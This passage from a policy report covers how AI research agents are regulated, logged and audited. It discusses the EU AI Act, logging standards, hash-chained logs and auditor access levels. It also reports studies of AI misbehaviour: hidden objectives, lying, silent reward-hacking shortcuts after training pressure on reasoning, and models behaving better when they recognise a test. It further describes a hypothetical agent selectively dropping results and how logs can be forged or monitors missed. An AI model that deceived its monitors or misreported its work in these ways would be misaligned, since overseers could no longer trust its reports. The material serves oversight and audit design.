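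The last case is an AI developer whose staff use an unreleased agent to help design the company's next model. Pistillo argues that the Act can apply even though no customer has the agent, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". That would cover use by staff in a European office. The Act might also apply if the agent ran in California and European staff used its results.

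A developer could argue that the Act covers general-purpose models only once they are on the market, and that its recitals exclude models used solely for research before then. Pistillo answers that the recitals also treat a model as on the market once its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The memorandum still describes the whole question as open.

The developer has another argument, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. According to the recitals, the duties on general-purpose models do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that tidies internal notes might meet that test, but the developer would find it much harder to argue that an agent writing the training code for its next commercial model is not essential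 to a product.

Even if Pistillo is right, the developer would not have to keep a decision log. AI research is not in Annex III, so the Act would cover the agent but not classify it as high-risk. The developer would have the duties for general-purpose models. For the most capable models, these include assessing large-scale risks and reporting serious incidents, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them. These duties do not include Article 12's automatic record of events.

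### What applies now

The European Union published the Omnibus on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to its recitals, the delay arose because technical standards were not ready and member states had been slow to set up national authorities. The main dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, with the changes included, are as follows.

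| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the first bans and staff training in AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of these and of the earlier rules |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses in Annex III, including logs |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products in Annex I, such as medical devices |

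The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026 and to Annex I systems from August 2027. As of December 2026, nobody in the EU has to keep Article 12 logs.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for incident reporting, because the Omnibus did not move that article. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see who could be required to report, and the Commission's timeline does not list incident reporting among the rules it began to enforce in August. The boundaries of the high-risk category are also unsettled. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft when the Omnibus came out.

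A high-risk system that goes on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type. The exemption suits a scanner that stays the same for ten years, but agents change more often. A developer that replaced an agent's underlying model would struggle to argue that the design had not changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

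### Freedom of research and unlogged systems

According to the recitals, the exemptions are needed to respect freedom of science, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects, and to avoid undermining research. There are also practical reasons for them. A doctoral student may write an agent in a week, change it daily and discard it within a month. If the high-risk rules applied, the student would need technical documentation, a risk management system and a formal assessment before using it. Even companies with legal departments have found the Act hard to comply with, and according to the Omnibus, the burden was heavier than expected. Most mistakes in a yeast laboratory also harm nobody, and other scientists can find them by repeating the work.

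The argument for applying the Act to internal models is that companies often run their most capable systems in-house months before customers or outside testers see them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. If internal general-purpose models fell outside the Act, it could cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its strongest. Replication also offers less protection here, because developers seldom publish enough for outsiders to repeat an experiment on an unreleased model.

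Both arguments are sound, but they concern different laboratories. The student's agent and the developer's agent may run on similar software, and the Act distinguishes between them by purpose, regardless of their capability or number. A log requirement limited to the most capable models would apply to a handful of companies and not to the student.

Narrowing Article 2(6) would not achieve that by itself, because a research agent that lost the exemption would still not be high-risk. The Commission can add uses to Annex III only within its eight existing areas, so adding research as an area would take another act of the Parliament and the Council. They amended more than forty provisions of the Act in July 2026 but did not add research.

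## What an agent's log must contain, and whether it can be trusted

Article 12 of the AI Act lets most providers decide which events their systems log. Researchers had begun to propose more specific log contents before the Act took effect, and standards bodies have since started working on the problem.

### Agent identifiers and activity logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., June 2024) assesses three ways to find out what agents are doing once people use them: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It presents them as options for further study and does not ask governments to impose them immediately.

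An agent identifier shows the recipient of an output that it came from an agent, and possibly which one. On a request to another program, it could be a short header like those that browsers send to websites. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an "agent card" with details such as test results for the underlying model, the agent's goals and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it. If every command the agent sent to the protein laboratory's robot carried an identifier, the robot's records would distinguish the agent's commands from a scientist's, even if both used the same login.

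Real-time monitoring software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can block them, but it need not store anything. An activity log stores the agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can work out later what happened. Chan and colleagues also suggest recording changes to the agent itself, such as new weights, and how it uses its memory. Memory matters in research because an agent that keeps notes may treat Tuesday's samples differently from Monday's, and investigators could not explain the difference from a log that left out the notes.

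Agents can also start other agents. To trace a decision across them, an investigator needs a separate identifier for each agent and a record of which agent started it. According to Chan and colleagues, no method existed in 2024 for determining when one agent had created another.

Agents are easier to document than people in one respect. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design them to log their activities automatically and in detail. Few chemists would keep such detailed records by hand. But the paper adds that agents work too fast, and at too large a scale, for traditional monitoring.

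### The standards under way in 2026

ISO/IEC 24970 is the international standard on AI logging. National standards bodies voted on a draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that the standard had reached its final draft by 5 June. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 and the European version as a final draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the planned date for European publication.

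A separate European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), refers to the international standard and adapts logging to the AI Act. The European standards bodies sent it out for comment in May 2026. Once the Commission formally recognises such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as sensor values or performance, from changes outside it, such as new users.

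The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started with agent identity. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how to tell agents from people in a company's systems and how to connect an agent's action to the person who authorised it. NIST plans a practical guide with worked examples. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October as the second article in a series on agent identity.

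That month NIST also published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), giving advice on agents that escape their operators' control. It mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, which describes much of the research inside AI companies.

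| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft by June 2026 | Logging capabilities and requirements, with a common model for describing events |
| CEN-CENELEC prEN 18229-1 | Draft out for comment, May 2026 | Events that help analyse hazards, reveal substantial changes to the system, or support monitoring by the provider and the deployer; specific entries for remote biometric identification |
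| Booth and colleagues | Draft concept paper; comments closed on 2 April 2026 | No required fields; proposes linking actions to an agent's identity and tracing the sources of its prompts and data |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary practices, October 2026 | Monitoring for unexpected activity, securing the monitors, and collecting and keeping evidence |

No document in the table was written for science. The European draft applies to any sector but, like the AI Act, it starts from risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It requires providers to keep reassessing which events to log, so a provider that learned its agents were reporting selectively would have to reconsider whether to log omissions like the 12 dropped runs.

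The American agencies' definition of an incident is similarly limited to significant actions that nobody told the agent to take and that compromise the operator's controls. If an agent switched off its own log, that would probably count as an incident. Dropping 12 results from an average probably would not, unless the laboratory had a rule against it.

### What developers disclose

Whatever the standards require, a laboratory depends on the records that its supplier's product keeps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It used public documents and let the developers correct the entries.

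Ten of the agents gave users detailed traces of their actions, with visible reasoning. Six showed only a summary of the reasoning, without details of tool calls. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only notified users when they reached a limit. Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether many of the agents sold to businesses let customers monitor individual runs.

Identification was weaker still, as only seven agents published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. One agent, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically, and any website can use a key published by OpenAI to confirm that a signed request came from it. A laboratory instrument could use the same method to refuse unsigned commands.

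These figures cover only what developers disclose, and a developer may keep excellent logs without publishing anything about them. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. The index also leaves out single-field products and agents that companies use only internally, which include many research agents. Still, the index shows that a laboratory renting a general-purpose agent can't assume it will receive a usable log. It would have to ask for one in the contract or build its own.

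### Making a log hard to alter

Someone who wants to hide a mistake may edit the log, and an agent with access to its own log could do the same. Altered transcripts came up in the investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face breach. Rules for laboratory software, such as 21 CFR Part 11, already require a protected audit trail, and engineers can build one in several ways.

The first step is to do the logging outside the agent's reach. A separate program, called a gateway, sits between the agent and its tools and records each request before passing it on. The agent has no password for the log's storage. The gateway should also block any request it can't log, since otherwise a full disk would let the agent carry on unrecorded.

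Append-only storage adds a second barrier, because it allows new entries but blocks changes and deletions until a set date. In the protein experiment, the result that arrived at 02:33 would be a new entry that refers to the 02:14 entry. An administrator might still be able to replace the entire store with a doctored copy.

A hash chain makes such a replacement detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length, and a tiny change to the text produces a completely different code. In the chain, each entry's code depends on the entry and on the previous entry's code. Real systems often use SHA-256, which produces 64-character codes. The toy version below adds the number in the entry to the previous code, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits.

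| Entry | Number recorded | Calculation | Check code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control yield, 92% of the starting level | (92 + 0) × 37 = 3,404 | 404 |
| 2 | New mixing time, 60 seconds | (60 + 404) × 37 = 17,168 | 168 |
| 3 | Control yield, 99% of the starting level | (99 + 168) × 37 = 9,879 | 879 |

Suppose someone changes the mixing time in entry 2 from 60 to 30 to hide the agent's change to the protocol. The calculation now gives (30 + 404) × 37 = 16,058, so the code should be 058, but the logged code is 168. If the forger corrects that code, entry 3 no longer fits, because (99 + 58) × 37 = 5,809, so its code should be 809, but the logged code is 879. The forger must therefore recalculate every code from entry 2 onwards. A computer can do that in moments, making the whole chain consistent again.

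To catch this, the laboratory has to give the latest code to an outsider at regular intervals. If a journal or a regulator received 879 at 02:35, a chain that now has 809 at entry 3 must have been rewritten. The outsider stores only a short code and never sees the research. But the code protects only entries made before it was sent, so a laboratory that sends one code at 06:00 could rewrite the night's work at 05:30. Keeping a full copy of the log outside the laboratory costs more and reveals more, but it lets an investigator recover the original entry instead of only detecting that something changed.

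None of these measures can prove that the log is complete. If a command reached the robot without passing through the gateway, the log has no entry for it, and every code is still correct. Numbering the entries exposes deletions but not events that nobody recorded. A hash also can't show that an entry is true, because the chain preserves faulty sensor readings in the same way as accurate ones.

An auditor can look for gaps in the log by comparing it with records that someone else keeps. Chan and colleagues recommend logs from both the deployer and the companies whose tools the agent uses. If the model's developer billed the laboratory for 2,100 requests and the log shows 2,000, the laboratory has to explain the missing 100. This check is less reliable if one company controls both records. If the laboratory ran its recipe comparison on three nights and handed over only the log of the best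 one, the auditor would need the bills for all three nights to notice. A master schedule like the one that drug-safety laboratories keep would also reveal the missing nights.

### Who can read it all

If an AI developer runs 1,000 agents, each taking 2,000 steps a day and logging 4 kilobytes per step, the log grows by 8 gigabytes a day, or about 1.3 billion words at six bytes a word. Reading one day's log at 250 words a minute would take about 89,000 hours, so the developer would need more than 11,000 full-time readers, or about 11 for every agent. Storing the logs is much easier, since a year of them comes to about 3 terabytes and fits on one hard disk.

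Reviewers can read a random sample instead. If one step in 1,000 is improper, a sample of 3,000 steps has a 95% chance of including at least one improper step. Reading it would take about 133 hours, or a day's work for 17 people. Sampling is a reasonable way to find a common fault, but if an agent does something terrible once that day, the sample has only a 0.15% chance of including it.

Targeted reading works better than random sampling when the reviewer knows what to look for. In the protein experiment, an auditor might start with the 12 dropped runs and the one protocol change. At 4 kilobytes each, those 13 entries would take about 35 minutes to read. Finding the dropped runs this way depends on the software labelling them as exclusions, and a common model for describing events, such as the one in ISO/IEC 24970, could help with that. A random sample is still useful for finding faults that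 nobody thought to label.

Another model can read everything, but the one Luo and colleagues used misjudged 26% of cases even when given the logs and code.

Even a much more accurate reviewer would produce many false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of improper steps and wrongly flags 1% of proper ones. Of the day's 2 million steps, 2,000 are improper. The reviewer flags 1,800 of them, along with nearly 20,000 proper ones, so only one flagged step in 12 is improper. People would need almost 1,000 hours to read the flagged steps, and 200 improper steps would still be missed.

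Two automated reviewers can also disagree about the same material. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledged a hint that had influenced their answers. One automated judge found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of cases, and another in 82.6%. The disagreement was systematic and came mostly from two kinds of hint, so checking more transcripts would not have removed it. An auditor who reports an AI reviewer's findings should therefore have people check a sample of the steps, including some that the reviewer passed as harmless.

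### Whether written reasoning explains a decision

Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log "their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". A gateway can record actions, but the only evidence of intent is usually the model's written reasoning, which may not describe what produced the decision.

Researchers often test this by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models acknowledged such hints less than 20% of the time.

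*Lie to Me* reports much higher rates, including 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Results depend heavily on the model, the hint and the method of judging, so an auditor can't use either figure to decide how far to trust a given transcript. The more useful finding may be that models mentioned hints involving social pressure less often than those involving rule-breaking. If the protein agent's instructions included a remark that the laboratory's director was hoping for recipe B, the remark could affect which runs the agent dropped without appearing in its reasoning.

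Other experiments interfere with the reasoning itself. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into a model's written reasoning and checks whether the model carries them forward. If the answer stays the same, the written steps probably weren't driving it. The paper finds that whether they do depends on the difficulty of the task. That gives some reason to trust reasoning more when a model needs the written steps, as it might in a long calculation, than when it makes a quick choice, as it may when it drops a run for looking wrong.

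Reasoning that is only partly faithful may also be worth keeping. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which compares models' reasoning with their final answers, cites an article in which the evaluation group METR argues that reasoning may be highly informative despite its "unfaithfulness". An influence may appear in a model's reasoning but not in its answer, and a laboratory that keeps only the morning summary would then have no record of it. Staufer and colleagues found that some products show customers only summarised reasoning, so the developer may hold the only full version.

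Training can make a model's written reasoning a less complete record of what it did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives results from a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, or ways to score well without doing the task properly, fell by 61%, as measured by related words in the reasoning. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

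If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 112 to about 459. A reviewer who searched the transcripts for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though silent shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop. Auditors can interpret a research agent's log more easily if the developer also discloses whether training put pressure on the agent's reasoning.

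An investigator can test a stated reason by running the decision again. Suppose the protein agent wrote that it dropped a run because of a blocked pipette. The investigator gives the same model the same instructions and error message, but changes the yield from low to high, and repeats this many times. If the agent usually keeps the high-yield runs, the yield influenced its choice, whatever reason it gave. The investigator needs a log of the exact inputs and model version, and the developer must still have that version available.

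### Privacy, trade secrets and deletion

A log complete enough for such a test may also contain a patient's records, a customer's secret formula or an unpublished discovery. Chan and colleagues note that business customers often want developers to keep no logs at all, and that data protection law may treat an agent's log as personal data. They also warn of surveillance, because as people hand more of their work to agents, the agents' logs reveal more about those people, and a government could obtain the logs from a few companies. This concern has since become more plausible, because nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

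One alternative to keeping a log is to monitor the agent in real time and store nothing. This can stop an agent from sending patients' names to an outside website, for example. But it catches only what somebody can recognise as wrong at that moment, so it wouldn't help a scientist who discovers a year later that a result can't be repeated.

Chan and colleagues propose limiting access to the logs. Some users could see only totals, and others individual entries without names. Investigators would get identifiable records only if they showed a compelling need or a third party approved the request. These limits help protect privacy, but trade secrets are harder to protect because an auditor may need to read a secret formula to judge the experiment. The company can let the auditor read it on the premises and give outsiders only the hash codes.

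Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so engineers can store the text separately and put only its hash, a code computed from the text, in the chain. If the laboratory later deletes a patient's details, the hash stays, the chain still works, and an auditor can see that an entry once existed. The laboratory should mix a random number into each text before computing its hash and delete that number along with the text. Otherwise someone could guess a likely name, compute its hash and look for a match.

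Once a log is deleted, nobody can check what it said, so the retention period matters. Chan and colleagues note that an agent's effects may appear long after it has stopped running, and that logs may have to outlast it by a significant time. A hospital that uses an agent to study its patients has good reason to delete identifiable records once it no longer needs them. A laboratory comparing two protein recipes has no patients to protect, and a night's log would probably take up a few megabytes, so it would struggle to justify deleting the log after 30 days.

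## How much access an auditor needs

To rerun an agent's disputed decision, an investigator needs the exact model that made it, which only the developer can provide. Before 2023, academics who wanted to study advanced models mostly had to use a company's API or study weaker models whose weights anyone could download.

### Structured access and safe harbours

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, looked for a middle option. Under structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, and outsiders use an interface that lets them do only what their work requires. To find out what researchers need, they reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. Company researchers wrote 37 of the papers, 26 of which studied only their employers' models. Academics wrote 18 and had similar in-house access for one.

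Seven of the 12 interviewees said that access often determined which projects they pursued. Eight said that developers disclosed too little about their models. One author published an explanation of a model's behaviour that assumed a particular training method, then learned that the developer had not used it.

Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" that would show the probabilities behind each output and allow fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples). Developers would also keep old versions running, offer related models of different sizes, and disclose more about how they trained them. Most evaluations in 2023 needed only ordinary queries, but the people they interviewed thought it important to go beyond such queries.

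Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and may miss rare failures. They also can't tell whether a harmless answer came from the model or from a filter around it. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

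Casper and colleagues also asked for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to code, documents, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. Even with complete access to a model's weights, an auditor could not tell from them that the developer had run a safety test five times and published the best result.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as a minimum because it gives direct evidence of how the system behaves, works for any type of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers are compatible, since a necessary minimum may still be too little for a rigorous audit.

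Some testers could not rely even on black-box access. Companies' terms of service often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but safety testers have to make such attempts, so they risk losing their accounts or being sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to respond to researchers' good-faith testing with lawsuits or account suspensions. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments and developers adopt targeted protections of this kind. These would cover only auditors who follow established best practices, and would be drafted to avoid a gap in liability.

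A safe harbour protects people who already have access but does not oblige a company to grant access. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that the EU's AI Act did not specify minimum conditions for outside scrutiny, and that British and American proposals on researcher access were not binding. Companies run programmes for academics, and *After the Award* (2026) covers ten schemes, six of them from OpenAI or Anthropic. But some, like OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, subsidise use of the ordinary API, which saves universities money but gives them no further access to the model.

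### What an evaluation interface must expose

An evaluation interface is the connection, usually an API, through which an outsider tests a model. If an auditor wanted to test the agent that compared protein recipes A and B and dropped 12 of the 200 runs, each kind of access would help answer a different question.

| Access | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Over many simulated nights, does the agent drop low yields more often than high ones? |
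| Probabilities | How close did it come to dropping the runs it kept? |
| Full written reasoning | Does it mention the yield before it calls a run a failure? |
| Fine-tuning | Does a little extra training bring out behaviour that earlier training had suppressed? |
| Internal workings | Are there signs that the model recognises the simulation as a test? |
| Versions with fewer safeguards | Does the model behave well by itself, or does a filter catch its mistakes? |
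| Tools and surrounding software | Did the fault come from the model, or from the program that gives it instructions and notes? |
| Developer's documents and test results | Did the developer already know about the problem? |

Seeing the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers can greatly reduce the testing an auditor has to do. Suppose the model must answer "keep" or "drop", and would drop a certain run 12% of the time. An auditor who sees only the answers needs about 1,000 attempts to measure that rate to within two percentage points, while one who sees the probabilities needs a single request. The reduction is smaller if the model reasons before answering, because each attempt produces different reasoning and so a different final probability.

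Auditors also need enough time and a high enough limit on requests. Suppose one simulated night takes 2,100 requests and the developer allows 60 a minute, which is enough for 41 nights a day. If the agent misreports its results on one night in 500, a week of non-stop testing has a 56% chance of missing the problem. Four weeks would cut that to 10%. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

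The developer can't supply everything in the table. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) notes that AI products usually combine a core model with smaller models and other software. In a laboratory, much of that software belongs to the laboratory or to the maker of its robots. An auditor with full access to the model but not to the program that passes it the night's readings could blame the model for a fault in that program. The paper also notes that developers often withdraw older models, which would prevent an auditor from reproducing a decision made last year.

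### "Appropriate" access under the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define this in detail. It recognises three standards: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues proposed a level of access for each. Their table refers to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer) and gradients (how small changes to the model's weights would affect a chosen measure of its performance).

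| | AL1: black-box | AL2: grey-box | AL3: white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Access to the model | Queries, full written reasoning, snapshots from training, versions without safety training, filters on or off | AL1 plus probabilities, sampling settings, the filters' responses, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | AL2 plus activations, gradients, the filters themselves, and fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines |
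| Information | System prompt, the model's tools and permissions, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | AL1 plus tool configurations and a detailed account of how the company tests | AL2 plus the make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, and the design of the software around an agent |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
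| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Releases that depend on the result |

The researchers matched the levels to the Code based on their own interpretation, and they expect the levels to change as practice does. The European Commission has a separate list of access types for its own inspections. Illinois law and some U.S. federal bills also contain access clauses.

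Charnock and colleagues think frontier developers could offer AL2 now, because it is unlikely to create serious security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards could probably handle the remaining risks. Developers have already provided parts of it. OpenAI, for example, has allowed fine-tuning on custom data and shown the probabilities of its models' outputs. AL3 was more experimental, and in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

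The levels are for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack, so they don't fit research agents perfectly. The design of the software around an agent appears only at AL3, among the most sensitive information. Yet the auditor of the protein agent would need that design from the start, because the software selects which measurements the model receives.

### AI Assurance Levels

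*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes another scale, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The cost figures are the paper's own rough estimates.

An **AAL-1 (limited assurance)** audit takes from a few weeks to a few months and costs about $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor tests one system through an API, sees its written reasoning and probabilities, and interviews a few key staff, but relies on the company's statements for most other things. The audit can reveal dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but not an undisclosed second system.

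**AAL-2, moderate assurance,** takes months and costs $1 million or more. The auditor gets a partial view of the model's internal workings, samples of its training and testing logs, records of management decisions, and interviews across several departments. The auditor uses these to repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model under audit is the one customers use. The auditor can catch carelessness and selective reporting in the areas sampled, but still has to assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

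An audit at **AAL-3 (high assurance)** lasts for years. The lead auditor has white-box access to every model, monitors the company continuously and may examine any system, process or decision. Someone other than the company must pay for the audit. According to the paper, this should expose most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs.

**AAL-4, very high assurance,** should work even against a rich and determined cheat. Several independent teams inspect buildings at short notice and check the computing hardware for tampering, and whistleblowers can earn rewards. The paper compares this level to verifying arms-control treaties. Like AAL-3, it could cost several million dollars a year.

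The level numbers do not match those of Charnock and colleagues, who place probabilities at their second level. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 it described the top two levels as not yet feasible, but estimated that with prompt investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

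For research agents, the most important increase in access is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. An AAL-1 audit of a company's chatbot could be accurate but leave out the thousands of agents building the next model, and those agents may have wider permissions than the chatbot. The paper calls this portfolio blindness. An AAL-2 audit covers the company's practices more broadly, so it is more likely to find the internal agents, but only if its samples include them. Audits can also go out of date, for example if a laboratory gives its agent a new tool the day after the audit.

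If a company refuses to hand something over and gives no adequate reason, the paper recommends that auditors draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

### What experiments found

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 study by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in a group led by Anthropic, directly tested the value of access. The researchers trained a language model to pursue a secret goal, which was to exploit the known biases of the program that scored its answers, even when this gave users worse results. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data all found the goal, but the fourth, which could only query the model through an API, did not.

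However, only one team worked without the extra access. The successful teams used several methods, including searching the training data and examining the model's internals, so the game can't show how much the weights alone would have helped. A developer might reasonably ask whether it could keep the weights private and let the auditor search the data.

In November, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured these trade-offs more systematically in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They varied how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how much computing capacity it could use. The auditor was a small neural network, and its number of parameters, or adjustable values, stood for computing capacity. They ran each combination 64 times.

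| | Measuring a fairness gap | Catching a substituted answer | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does the model treat two groups on average? | Did the developer pass off the model's answer to another input as the real one? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models tested | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
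| Queries or transcripts | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | At least 100 and at most 3,000 for each model |
| Auditor's parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and computing | Access | Access to one internal layer |

More queries cut the average error in estimating the fairness gap by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor had enough computing capacity. Greater access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone.

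Goyal and colleagues scored the other two tasks by how well the auditor ranked suspicious answers above honest ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the auditor saw only the final answers, it scored about 0.5 at catching substitutions, however many queries it made. Access to the raw score behind each answer raised that result by 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output by another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. The layer between those two added almost nothing.

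Lie detection was the clearest case of one resource partly replacing another. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the model's internal layers, the auditor averaged 0.90. With 100 transcripts and access to one layer, it averaged 0.92, so seeing that layer helped slightly more than having 30 times as many transcripts. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it reached 0.98. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less on average, and making the auditor 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

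How well the auditor did with a given level of access varied by model. From the text alone, the auditor scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so a law that set one level of access for every model could require too much access from one developer and too little from another.

These scores fell sharply on kinds of lies the auditor had not been trained on. It had learned from models that the researchers had instructed to deceive, and on that kind of lie it averaged 0.99 with the most data and full access. On other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a harmful question, it averaged 0.67. Extra transcripts often made it slightly worse on the new kinds, and access to internal layers also made it worse on one of them, probably because the auditor learned details specific to its training examples.

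The experiment has other limits. The simulated auditors learned from examples labelled with the correct answers, which real auditors seldom have. They also could not use one answer to choose the next question. A better method might achieve more with the same resources, so the scores are a minimum. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to weights, training data or logs, so their finding that deeper layers add little does not contradict the auditing game, in which the successful teams had both weights and data.

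None of the three tasks involved a research agent, but each resembles part of an audit of the protein agent. To learn whether the agent drops low yields more often than high ones, the auditor needs to compare two averages, and many simulated runs would probably be enough. To learn whether "blocked pipette" was the agent's real reason, seeing one of the model's internal layers might help more than reading another thousand transcripts. Final answers alone may not reveal whether the developer is showing the auditor a different model from the one the laboratory uses.

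Regulators could use such results to let a company reveal less in return for allowing more queries and computing. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful, because some faults, such as hidden triggers planted in a model, are very hard to find from outside even with full documentation. The substituted answers support their doubt, since no number of queries made up for seeing only the final answers.

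### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, gives another reason to examine a model's internals. Models increasingly notice when they are being tested, and some behave better as a result. More black-box tests could then give a more precise measurement of how a model behaves under test rather than how it behaves in use.

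Apollo Research cites an experiment it ran with OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed the parts of the model's written reasoning that mentioned a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting reasoning that mentioned a test cut the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor who can only read the reasoning can't run this experiment, because it requires editing the text while the model works.

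A model can also recognise a test without writing it down. Anthropic found signs that its Mythos Preview model recognised a test in the model's internal workings 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% in its written reasoning. When Anthropic suppressed these internal signals, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators should be able to see a model's activations and full written reasoning, fine-tune the model, and test versions with fewer safeguards. If a company's own staff can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, outsiders should be able to do so too. More generally, Apollo wants outsiders to have the same kinds of access as internal testers, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

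Apollo Research would benefit from this policy because it performs such evaluations for AI companies, but the o3 result is good evidence that ordinary tests can understate misbehaviour. The case for requiring access to activations in every audit is weaker. The o3 experiment needed control over the written reasoning, which a developer could provide without exposing the weights. And the results of Goyal and colleagues suggest that a detector trained on one kind of deception may miss another, even with access to the model's internals.

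Parity has a weakness of its own, since a company that tests its research agents superficially would owe outsiders only superficial access.

### Why companies limit access

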